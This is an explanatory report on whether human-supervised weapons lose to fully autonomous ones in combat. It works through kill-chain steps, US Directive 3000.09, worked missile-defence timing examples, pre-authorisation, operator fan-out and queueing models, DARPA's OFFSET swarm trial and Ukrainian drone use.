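# Evidence on whether human-supervised weapons lose to fully autonomous ones in combat

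## What is being compared when supervised weapons are set against autonomous ones?

An autonomous weapon, once a person has switched it on, finds and attacks targets using its own sensors and software. Such weapons are not new. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, counts among them the Phalanx gun that defends warships, the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot air-defence batteries and Harpy-type drones. Under defined conditions, all of these can attack without a person firing each shot. The Israeli Harpy has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s. The older systems mostly look for things that stand out, such as a missile against an empty sky. Software that learns from examples can now pick out vehicles and people on the ground, so armies can consider automating attacks that used to need a person to identify the target by sight.

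Armed forces usually defend that step as a necessity of combat. The Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to the doctrine, as quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report, the speed of future warfare and rivals' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is a cautious version of a common military argument that a weapon that waits for a human decision will lose to one that does not. Opponents answer that enemies can easily fool autonomous weapons, and that supervised weapons fight as well or better. Evidence can bear on both claims because they are about who wins, but it is hard to interpret without knowing exactly which human action each side wants to keep or remove.

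### The steps of an attack

The kill chain is soldiers' name for the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. A small drone sent to attack a tank, for example, has to fly to the right area (navigate) and look over the ground (search). Someone or something has to tell that the shape under the trees is a tank and not a tractor (recognise), choose this tank rather than the one beside it (select), and permit the attack (authorise). The drone then has to hit a target that may be moving (guide to impact), and afterwards someone will want to check whether the strike worked (assess).

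Engineers can automate any one of these steps and leave the rest to people. Autopilots, for example, automate navigation. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, runs drone footage through recognition software and passes the results to analysts, who decide how to act on them. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a person flew earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, and gave up control only for the final dive, which the software could complete even after losing the radio link. Software that steers a weapon through its last stretch of flight to a target already chosen is called terminal guidance. A person has picked the target, although the drone looks autonomous on video because nobody is steering it when it hits.

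The dispute is about two steps, selecting a target and authorising the attack. A pilot flying a drone by hand does both at once, but software can separate them. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can recognise targets, track them and coordinate with one another, and according to Just Security they could run a whole mission alone. Yet in a 2023 interview Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call to engage or abort, so the software proposes a target and a person authorises the attack. If the army dropped the requirement for human approval, the same hardware would be a fully autonomous weapon.

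### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

People who write about these weapons sort them by the person's role in the "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks without approval, but a person watches and can veto. With the human out of the loop, a person can neither approve nor veto an attack. The first two kinds of weapon are human-supervised, and the third is fully autonomous.

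"In the loop" covers very different roles, such as flying a drone by remote control and approving a target chosen by an autonomous machine. The pilot of an FPV drone (a small, cheap attack drone flown through its own camera view) steers and aims it by hand over a data link until impact, which takes skill, undivided attention and a clear picture down to the last second. An operator supervising an autonomous weapon may only have to see a box drawn round a tank on a screen and press a button, and needs the link only long enough to receive the image and send back approval.

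| Step | Remote control | Supervised autonomy | Full autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigate | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Search | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Recognise | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Person | Machine, subject to a person's approval or veto | Machine |
| Authorise | Person | Person approves, or can veto | Nobody after launch |
| Guide to impact | Person | Machine | Machine |
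| Assess | Person | Person or machine | Person or machine |

A supervised autonomous weapon differs from a remotely controlled one in nearly every respect, but it needs to differ from a fully autonomous one only in that a person can approve or stop an attack. Comparing hand-flown drones with fully autonomous ones therefore measures half a dozen changes together, most of them unrelated to human permission.

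Full autonomy does not remove people entirely, either. Someone still launches the weapon, normally under a pre-authorisation, which is a human decision, made before contact, to permit attacks on a stated class of target within a stated area and time. Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that a human has always decided to kill, since the weapon only executes targeting rules that people gave it. That seems right, but full autonomy does remove the later human decision about whether to attack a particular object, based on the latest information about it.

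### The definition in Directive 3000.09

Most writers quote the official definition in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one can engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives the example of certain "fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves on a target that a person has identified.

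The Pentagon directive uses "autonomous" more broadly than most public debate does. Heller quotes a line of its glossary that includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override but which need no further input to attack. A weapon with a human on the loop is therefore autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, but not fully autonomous in the sense that matters for the claim that supervised weapons lose. Even specialists can get this wrong. An earlier edition of the same briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023), equates the directive's definition with "human out of the loop" and contrasts it with supervised systems.

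The boundary with semi-autonomous weapons is also unclear. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, the directive's wording does not settle whether an operator selected those targets. A field report that calls such a swarm "semi-autonomous" or "autonomous" therefore gives little information about what anyone decided.

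US policy does not require a human in the loop either. The directive calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person can exercise that judgment by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack are exempt from this review, provided they engage objects and not people. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but this describes practice, not a requirement of the written policy.

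That policy is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an updated directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what safeguards would apply if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to be public, so the 2023 wording remains current. The memorandum also calls for military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Read literally, that requirement is hard to reconcile with a weapon nobody can monitor or stop, although the memorandum does not state this conclusion.

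### How supervision could cost a fight

Delay is the drawback of human supervision that people mention most. A person needs time to look, judge and answer, and meanwhile the target can move, hide or shoot. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side has the advantage. How much a few seconds matter depends on how long the rest of the cycle takes. Waiting five seconds for approval adds less than half a per cent to the mission of a drone that has flown for twenty minutes to reach its search area, but it uses up half the time left when a missile is ten seconds from a ship.

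A human's approval also has to reach the weapon, and jamming (radio interference that cuts a weapon's link to its operator or to satellite navigation) can block it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants a legal minimum of human involvement, nevertheless calls this the strongest operational case for removing the person. The problem is worse for remote control than for supervised autonomy, because a pilot needs the link throughout. A weapon with a human on the loop may be designed to hold fire when the link drops, in which case supervision has prevented an attack, or to carry on, in which case it is fully autonomous for as long as the jamming lasts.

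Human supervision is also limited by how much one person can attend to. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian system that searches drone and camera feeds, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, with people still validating the targets. At that rate, they would have to validate about 70 an hour, day and night, which is feasible for a room of analysts but not for one person. An army in this position can hire more analysts, strike fewer targets, or let approval become a formality. The same article expresses concern about the last option, and Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks on-the-loop oversight becomes a formality under realistic conditions. Approval of this kind is little handicap in combat, but it provides no check either. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would count the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects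 targets as a weapon system itself. On that view, the question of who is really choosing the targets arises well before any drone takes off.

The fourth possible disadvantage is the most speculative. Software trained on many simulated battles may find manoeuvres, or ways of timing a joint attack, that no officer would have planned, and a force that uses only tactics people think of would miss them. This seems to be a problem mainly for remote control, because a person who approves only the target still lets the software control how the machine flies. Target approval would interfere only with tactics that depend on switching targets mid-attack, faster than anyone can approve.

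Removing the human operator can also hurt combat performance. Americans for Responsible Innovation stresses that learned software can fail without warning on scenes unlike its training data, and that adversaries will try to exploit this. An alert operator might catch some of those errors. Heller is sceptical of such operators, citing decades of psychological research on how badly people judge under stress and danger. He is writing about compliance with the law of war, but his point also applies to combat performance. Removing the operator could therefore help, hurt or make little difference.

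### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would run the same machine, with the same sensors and munitions, against the same enemy, with and without human authorisation. A drone like the Altius, which can operate either way, would suit. The enemy would have to be free to jam, hide and deceive. The directive already requires US weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The testers would count attacks on wrong targets and their own side's losses as well as hits. They would also have to give the supervised version a readable screen, a sensible workload and pre-authorisation wherever a real commander would grant it, so that they don't mistake the effects of a bad interface for those of human supervision.

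Comparisons from real wars rarely come close to this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 drones flown by hand 20 hit their targets, that 60 hit when software does the flying and a person approves each attack, and that 65 hit when nobody approves. Someone who compares the first figure with the last will report that autonomy more than tripled the hit rate. Write R for the result under remote control, S under supervised autonomy and A under full autonomy:

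A − R = (S − R) + (A − S)

The total gain here is 45 hits. Better guidance and the rest of the automation (S − R) account for 40 of them, and removing the person (A − S) accounts for 5. Only A − S bears on the claim that supervised weapons lose to autonomous ones. Reported hit rates for AI-guided drones in Ukraine need to be split the same way before they can support that claim.

Price and quantity also confuse the comparison. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, he spoke of "low-cost, high-precision strike" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's approved mission, which includes "winning the cost exchange". Drones could do both even if a person approved every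 attack.

Differences in the number of weapons are hard to classify because they are not always a confound. If a shortage of operators limits how many drones an army can use, removing operators allows it to use more, and the extra drones belong in A − S. They don't belong there if the limit is money or factory output.

Heller lists force protection among the expected advantages of autonomous weapons, along with precision and speed. Keeping soldiers alive is a real advantage, but it comes from their distance from the fighting, which remote control can also provide. The Cipher Brief describes a Ukrainian brigade that reported losing up to seventy per cent of its drone operators in a single week, and a defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, who wants operators off the battlefield. His ultimate objective is full autonomy, but his near-term goal is to let operators control their drones from anywhere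 in the country, which would protect them and leave every decision in human hands. The same article reports that in late 2025 Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days while their operators stayed in safe locations.

### Why the size of the gap sets the price of restraint

If A − S is small, a state can require human approval and give up little, even against an enemy that does not require it. With the invented figures above, about 108 supervised drones score as many hits as 100 fully autonomous ones, so the state would have to buy about eight per cent more drones and pay the operators. If approval instead cut the hits from 65 to 20, the army would need 325 supervised drones to match 100 autonomous ones, and few governments would accept that for long.

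More weapons cannot always make up for the delay that human supervision adds. A warship that fires too late at one missile may not get a second chance, and extra interceptors don't help if the same person must approve every launch. The disadvantage of supervision therefore varies from one kind of fight to another, and a sensible rule would vary with it. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require a window of at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defensive systems. A five-second delay makes almost no difference against a parked lorry. How much the rule would weaken a military overall depends on how many of the fights that five seconds could decide fall outside its exceptions.

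## When is a human decision too slow?

Human approval is too slow only when it takes longer than the time between the first and last moments a weapon could usefully fire. In missile defence that time is very short, and armed forces have used automatic modes there for about four decades.

### Automatic defensive modes

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, is a warship's last defence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*, it fires at missiles that come within about a mile. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that mile in about five seconds, so the crew has to make its main decision earlier, when it sets the gun to manual or automatic. In automatic, the gun finds, tracks and shoots at whatever matches its settings. Sailors can order it to hold fire, but they have only those few seconds to notice a mistake.

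Aegis and Patriot, which fire longer-range missiles, offer more choices of operating mode. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compares them. In the most manual mode, a person labels each radar track as friendly, unknown or hostile. In the semi-automatic mode, software picks out the threats and a person orders each engagement, which puts the person in the loop. In the automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets set parameters unless a person halts it, which puts the person on the loop. A Patriot crew can also abort an interceptor in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the system for 35 years.

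Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets just before they hit a tank, leave even less time. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 200 metres per second arrives in half a second. The crew decides whether to switch the system on, knowing that its blast can injure soldiers walking alongside. Once it is on, nobody can realistically veto a shot, so it is close to fully autonomous. A version that waited for approval would be useless. This is the clearest case for removing the human, although the intended target is a rocket and not a person or a vehicle.

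Patriot's history shows that even a single weapon may need different modes for different targets. Hawley recounts that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The army first told Patriot crews not to use it, because lower airspace is crowded and ambiguous and the software was too "brittle" to handle unusual tracks reliably. The army changed its position because of ballistic missiles. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 because, in Hawley's judgement, such engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part directly.

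After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the US Air Force tightened human control by barring them from firing without its specific authorisation. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since there is often too little time to request authorisation when a ballistic missile is incoming. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much the rule would have weakened missile defence. Authorisation from the Air Force was also much slower than approval by the person at the console.

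The American frigate USS Stark appears to have suffered in a 1987 attack because its Phalanx gun was not on automatic. An Iraqi jet hit the ship with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 sailors. The captain, Glenn Brindel, normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. He said he had no time to switch it to automatic.

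But a lot else went wrong. A lookout warned of an inbound missile, but nobody told the officer responsible for responding (U.S. Naval Institute, *Stark Report*). The ship had not turned to a position from which the Phalanx could fire (Los Angeles Times, *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*). Investigators also suspected a fault in the gun, which should have alerted the crew even in manual mode (Los Angeles Times, *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*). The navy's inquiry blamed serious command deficiencies and found that the ship's combat system could have defended it if the crew had used it properly (Los Angeles Times, *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*). Automatic mode might have protected the Stark, but the case is weak evidence that the ship was hit because it waited for a human decision.

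A year later, the crew of another American warship, the USS Vincennes, decided fast enough but wrongly, and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. CSET reports that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, while the crew reported a descending military one.

### What ten seconds cost: an illustrative example

The numbers here are invented. Radar detects a missile 25 km away, flying at 800 m/s straight towards its target. The defenders' interceptors fly at 1,000 m/s, so the two close at 1,800 m/s. The system needs 8 seconds to track the missile before the first shot and 3 seconds after each shot to check whether it hit. An interceptor cannot hit anything closer than 2 km. Each shot has a 0.7 chance of destroying the missile.

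| | Fire at once | Fire after a 10-second human decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First launch | At 8.0 s, missile 18.6 km away | At 18.0 s, missile 10.6 km away |
| First intercept | At 18.3 s, 10.3 km away | At 23.9 s, 5.9 km away |
| Second launch possible | At 21.3 s, missile 7.9 km away | At 26.9 s, missile 3.5 km away |
| Second intercept | At 25.7 s, 4.4 km away | Would be 1.9 km away, which is too close |
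| Useful shots | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of stopping the missile | 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 | 0.70 |

The delay raises the share of missiles that get through from 9 per cent to 30 per cent, assuming the two shots fail independently. If a decoy or a software error would defeat both interceptors in the same way, the second shot adds less protection and the delay makes less difference.

The result also depends heavily on the inputs. The delayed second shot fails by only about 60 metres, and a decision within 9.75 seconds would have kept both shots. A delay makes no difference until it removes a whole shot. If radar detected the missile at 50 km, the defenders would get three shots with or without the ten-second delay. If it first detected the missile at 12 km, they would get one shot by firing at once and none after the delay, because the missile would arrive in 15 seconds.

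The effect of a delay also depends on whether the person approves the engagement once or approves every shot. In the 25 km case, the defenders could take five seconds to approve the whole engagement without losing a shot. Taking five seconds before each launch would lose them the second shot, because they can spend at most about 3.5 seconds on each decision and still fire twice. If its exception for time-critical defence did not apply, the five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes could therefore be harmless in this fight or lose the defenders a shot, depending on what counts as one engagement.

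### Giving permission in advance

Commanders can avoid the delay by authorising the automatic mode before an attack. For example, a commander might permit the battery to engage fast objects that approach the site from a given direction during the next hour. The battery then fires at 8 seconds and has time for two shots, which restores the 0.91 chance of a hit. A person still watches and can veto the engagement.

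The person's ten-second decision now overlaps with the interceptor's flight. Someone who starts deciding at launch and takes the full ten seconds finishes 18 seconds after detection, a third of a second before the first intercept. That leaves just enough time to abort if the command arrives instantly. Someone who starts looking during the 8 seconds of tracking has more time to spare.

A fully autonomous battery would also score 0.91, so A − S, as defined earlier, is zero here if the supervised weapon has a person on the loop. The 0.21 difference in the table is between two forms of supervision, a person in the loop and a person on the loop. An argument that a person in the loop is too slow therefore does not show that a person on the loop is too slow.

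Armed forces already have terms for such permissions. *Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece in The American Mind, argues that weapons control statuses, the standing orders that tell air-defence crews how freely they may fire, extend naturally to autonomous systems. Directive 3000.09, as annotated by Scharre (2023), similarly requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute proposes also tying permission to the weapon's condition. If a sensor or an identity check failed, permission would end immediately and return only after evidence of recovery had persisted for some time.

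The drawback is that the commander decides earlier, with less information. This matters little when the permitted class of targets is easy to describe and few innocent objects resemble it. CNA's *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* counts the local defence of ships as a limited-risk use of autonomy because the chance of collateral damage at sea is relatively low. Brindel's worry about friendly aircraft over a busy gulf shows that this risk is not always negligible.

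The veto may also be less useful than it appears. Hawley thinks people are very poor at watching an automated system for hours and then intervening correctly, and he regards such a system with an inadequately trained crew as effectively fully automated. Americans for Responsible Innovation estimates that people need about three seconds to build minimal awareness of a situation, and that their awareness keeps improving until about seven seconds. The estimate relies partly on a laboratory study of drivers, so the exact figures may not apply to an air-defence console. These are good reasons to doubt that the veto will catch mistakes, but they are not good reasons to think that keeping it loses battles.

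### Interceptor drones

Ukraine's interceptor drones, small aircraft that ram or blow up attack drones, show how human approval can fit into a fast engagement. *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works on LITAVR*, from Censor.NET, describes one made by the Ukrainian company F-Drones. Its guidance system highlights a target from up to 2 km away, depending on the weather. After the operator confirms the target by eye and presses an "Intercept" button, the drone flies to it by itself. The pilot can still control the drone's thrust and detonate it remotely.

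The LITAVR interceptor has a top speed of 300 km/h. The Russian attack drone it often targets, the propeller-driven Shahed, cruises at about 180 km/h. The interceptor needs about a minute to close a 2 km gap from behind and about 15 seconds head-on. It keeps flying towards the target while the operator checks it, so a few seconds of checking need not delay the interception. A faster target or a later lock-on, for instance in cloud, would leave less time to check.

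F-Drones has built terminal guidance into every LITAVR since March 2026, and Ukrainian forces already use the drone to shoot down Shaheds and similar aircraft. Censor.NET gives no interception rate from before or after the change, so these interceptions show that a weapon with a button can work, but not whether it would work better without one. Its report says terminal guidance is often an intermediate step towards full autonomy for manufacturers. The more likely motive for removing the button is the number of operators needed to defend against a mass raid.

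### Fights that last minutes or hours

Most attacks on ground targets or ships allow far more time for a human decision. Suppose a target stays exposed for ten minutes on average and is equally likely to disappear at any moment. A ten-second delay for approval then loses fewer than 2 per cent of targets. If the average exposure is only twenty seconds, as when vehicles dash across a gap between two woods, the same delay loses 39 per cent.

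An FPV drone pilot usually has time to decide because the drone can follow a vehicle or circle in the meantime. The pilot is steering by hand, so removing a separate approval step would save no time unless software also took over the flying. Seconds matter when a soldier is about to reach a doorway or the drone's battery is nearly empty. Even then, the pilot may find another target, whereas an air defense unit cannot make up for missing its last chance to intercept an incoming missile.

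The shell's flight is a large part of the delay in artillery fire. A shell fired at a target 20 km away spends about a minute in the air, and before that someone has to find the target, pass on its position and aim the gun. Taking ten more seconds for a human decision could let an enemy gun crew escape if it is just driving away, but saving ten seconds on any other step would help equally.

Strikes on ships take even longer. A missile flying at 300 m/s takes more than five minutes to travel 100 km, during which a ship at 30 knots moves about 5 km. A ten-second approval before launch gives the ship time to move about 150 metres further. The missile has to search for the ship with its own sensor when it arrives, so the extra distance rarely matters.

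CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, names faster reactions to enemy attacks as a possible advantage of autonomous weapons. But in a passage that Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes, Scharre adds that for many uses a person could stay in the loop without much delay. That seems right for slower fights. Approval can still take minutes or hours if a request has to go through several headquarters, but an army can fix that by letting the operator decide.

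### The "Chocolate Factory" argument

Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, make a broader case against human approval, based on the pace of a whole battle rather than a single shot. *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* draws its analogy from a television comedy in which two women wrap chocolates on an accelerating conveyor belt. When they fall behind, they hide the unwrapped ones in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to speed up.

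Their target is the common assumption that people and machines together must outperform either alone, because each has abilities that the other lacks. They reply that the setting can ruin the combination, in three steps:

1. More sensors, more autonomous machines and denser networks produce more decisions, and more complex ones, in less time. Small human delays make later decisions out of date, so the damage compounds.
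2. Decisions pile up in front of people who cannot slow the clock. They become tired and overloaded, and decide badly, late or not at all.
3. To clear the backlog, they improvise. They approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the software without checking, or change its settings without permission. At best the result is an illusion of human control, and at worst the improvisations cause failures that nobody planned for.

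The argument's first step is sound when there is little time to spare. In the missile example, a five-second approval before each shot did more harm than a single nine-second approval, a small-scale example of the compounding described in the argument. But the argument extends to high-intensity war in general, and much of such a war consists of attacks on targets that will still be there ten seconds later.

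For the other two steps, their main military evidence is testimony about Lavender, a system Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One intelligence officer described a queue of another 36,000 targets. Another user spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt like "a stamp of approval". They were under pressure because the list was long, not because weapons were about to arrive. The testimony is disturbing evidence about the quality of human review, but it doesn't show that Israel lost any fights because of it.

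Patriot better supports the claim about deference. CSET describes army training and guidance that biased crews towards reacting quickly and trusting the system without question. But if a crew approves whatever the software recommends, a supervised weapon performs much like an autonomous one, errors included. Supervised weapons lose to autonomous ones only if the person makes the outcome worse than the software would have alone, by delaying the software, vetoing good shots or tampering with the system. Hill and Gerras describe plausible ways this could happen but don't measure how often it does.

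Bundling decisions is also less damning than its critics suggest. They object that someone who approves a bundle knows less about each decision in it, and that a human "in the loop" quietly becomes a human "on the loop". With pre-authorisation, a commander openly accepts the same trade-off by deciding in advance which objects a battery may engage and for how long. That commander is in a better position than an exhausted operator who starts approving tracks in batches. Pre-authorisation still reduces human control, but the weapon remains supervised and can keep pace.

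Hill and Gerras's *Beyond Belief* (2024), the last essay in their series, quotes Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, as saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall added that people could still watch what the AI does, but he thought that trying to intervene would also lose the fight. The essay calls for rigorous tests of AI against the best human experts and says that this effort has barely begun, so Kendall's claim is still a prediction. It is most plausible for a raid by dozens of missiles at once, where separate approvals would quickly use up any spare time. A single order covering the whole raid would avoid most of that delay, and the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot already allow one.

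## How many weapons can one person supervise?

A supervisor who can judge any single attack in time may still fall behind when many weapons need a decision at once. The number of machines one person can handle before performance falls, called the fan-out, depends on how often each machine needs attention and for how long.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to deal with it. (They call this "interaction effort", because much of it is thinking, which is hard to time.)

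Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a drone searches by itself for 60 seconds and then needs 12 seconds of attention, one operator can supervise (60 + 12) / 12 = 6 drones, a number called the fan-out. While the operator deals with one drone, the other five keep searching. An FPV drone flown by hand needs almost constant attention, so its fan-out is about one.

In practice an operator will usually manage fewer than six. Olsen and Goodrich note that interaction takes longer as the number of machines grows, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. If each interaction takes 18 seconds instead of 12, the fan-out drops to just over four. Fan-out also depends on how much the operator trusts the machines. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks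 it can, and find that the older formulas overestimate fan-out. An operator who nervously checks each drone after 30 seconds, when it could have gone 60, can handle only three or four.

The formula also assumes that the machines need attention one at a time. If both times vary randomly around their averages, each of the six drones waits about 17 seconds for the operator whenever it needs help, even though the operator is idle a fifth of the time.

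A Ukrainian unit called Lasar's Group has raised its fan-out by automating only the flight, while its pilots still decide on and aim every attack. According to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, the unit's heavy bomber drones fly for over 25 minutes each way, and a mass raid used to need a pilot for each drone. Route-planning software now lets one pilot handle up to five, connecting to each for a few minutes to line up its strike. If "a few minutes" means four and the round trip takes 50, the formula gives a fan-out of 13.5, so five looks cautious.

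### Approvals as a queue

A weapon that flies, searches and aims by itself needs its supervisor only when it has found something to attack. Its request then joins a queue with those from other weapons. If a decision takes 10 seconds on average, one supervisor can handle six requests a minute. But requests come in clumps, so several will often be waiting even if the supervisor can keep up with the average rate.

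The standard model of a queue with one server assumes that requests arrive at random, that decision times vary (many short, a few long) and that the supervisor takes requests in order. If λ requests arrive each minute and the supervisor can clear μ, the average wait before the supervisor starts on a request is

λ / (μ × (μ − λ)) minutes

In a simple queueing model, suppose one supervisor can handle an average of six requests a minute. If three requests arrive per minute, the average wait before review is 3 / (6 × 3) minutes, or 10 seconds. If five arrive per minute, it is 5 / (6 × 1) minutes, or 50 seconds. At six or more per minute, the queue keeps growing while that rate lasts.

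The table adds larger teams and shows how many targets would disappear before the supervisor finished deciding. It uses the two average exposure times from the earlier discussion of ground targets, twenty seconds and ten minutes.

| Supervisors | Requests a minute | Average wait | Lost, ten-minute exposure | Lost, twenty-second exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 10 s | 3% | 50% |
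| 1 | 5 | 50 s | 9% | 75% |
| 2 | 5 | 2 s | 2% | 38% |
| 10 | 50 | 3 s | 2% | 41% |

Adding a second supervisor cuts the average wait from 50 seconds to about 2, because a request waits only when both supervisors are busy. Larger teams shorten the wait even when each person's workload stays the same. Ten people sharing fifty requests a minute are each as busy as one person handling five, but the average wait is only 3 seconds. These short waits require that any supervisor can take any weapon's request. If two supervisors each handled only their own half of the weapons, requests would wait about 7 seconds.

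Part of the apparent slowness of human supervision is therefore a shortage of staff, which may take few people to fix. A force that made 1,000 attacks an hour would generate about 17 requests a minute, and four supervisors sharing a queue could answer them after an average wait of less than 4 seconds. If the targets were ambiguous and each decision took a full minute, the force would need about 20 supervisors. Either number is small compared with the crews that launch, repair and rearm 1,000 drones.

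### When adding staff does not help

Sometimes a military cannot add supervisors. A fighter has one or two seats, and a pilot directing robot wingmen also has to fly the aircraft. Supervisors elsewhere could take over, but only if the data link can carry pictures to them, which jamming may prevent. Training also takes time, so a country already short of soldiers can't staff a new control room during an offensive.

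Surges are a problem even for a well-staffed army. Supervisors who can keep up during an average hour will fall behind during a massed assault, and a team large enough for the assault will sit idle most of the week. Sharing supervisors between sectors helps if the enemy attacks one sector at a time.

Adding supervisors also does not shorten any single decision. In the missile example, a ten-second delay prevented the defenders from taking a second shot, and it would have done so with ten supervisors as well as with one. The last column of the table shows the same limit. About a third of the targets exposed for twenty seconds are gone before anyone can finish looking at them, no matter how many supervisors there are.

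### One commander and a hundred robots

The best field measurements come from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In its final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, a single commander in a virtual-reality headset sent small drones and ground robots through an army training town to gather intelligence and find a high-value target. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

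Over twelve shifts, a model estimated the commander's workload every five seconds using data from a chest strap, a microphone and a noise meter, on a scale where 60 or more counted as overload. About 3 per cent of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) reached that level. On one shift, a commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated.

Some periods were worse than the average suggests. During the first 35 minutes of that shift, with distinguished visitors watching and orders to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload. The longest overload lasted over four minutes and came the next day, when the radio network kept failing. In a battle, requests for approval would probably bunch up at moments like these.

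Only two commanders took part, and both had helped develop the system, so ordinary soldiers might cope less well. The workload figures are also rough, because the headset left no room for an eye tracker. Adams and colleagues instead estimated visual workload, probably the most important part of the job, from an older model of someone supervising one aircraft.

What the commanders were supervising is a bigger limitation for the question of approval. According to Adams, quoted by engineers.scot (2024), a commander selects a "play" and makes minor adjustments to it, like a quarterback. Software chose which vehicles would carry it out. Printed tags with codes that the robots' cameras could easily read stood in for enemies, so nobody had to decide whether an unclear image showed a tank or a tractor. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video of little use outdoors because the pictures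 were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles kept losing contact. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable recognition could raise the workload.

One commander said he felt "red lined" when he could not trust the software to assign vehicles and had to pick them individually. Approving attacks one by one demands the same kind of individual attention. Although the trial is good evidence that one person can direct a hundred robots as groups, it is therefore weak evidence that one person can check all their targets.

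The display also lagged at times by half a minute or more, and the commanders kept giving orders even though they knew the positions it showed were wrong. One called this "flying blind". A supervisor in that position could approve an attack promptly, but base the decision on a scene that had since changed.

On the last day the two commanders shared the job, with 140 real vehicles in the launch area. The commander wearing sensors stayed in the normal range for the whole shift. The other, who wore none, felt busier than usual because of the extra talking and having to work out whose orders had caused what. The queueing model doesn't include this extra work of coordinating.

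Another DARPA event, a contest for robots exploring underground, also allowed each team only one supervisor. One team designed its robots to need very little human attention. But *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) recounts that the team gave its supervisor a larger role after the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location for an object. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, then fell drastically after seemingly small improvements to the interface. When the interface is poor, the measured fan-out may reflect the interface more than the supervisor's capacity.

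### Small drone groups in Ukraine

Ukrainian units have used software from Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine, to coordinate groups of drones in combat. The software works out the order of attacks and adjusts when, for instance, a battery runs low, according to *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. TechUkraine concluded in *How Ukraine is Using Autonomous Drone Swarms in Combat* (2025) that Ukrainian troops had "moved beyond human-in-the-loop drone operations".

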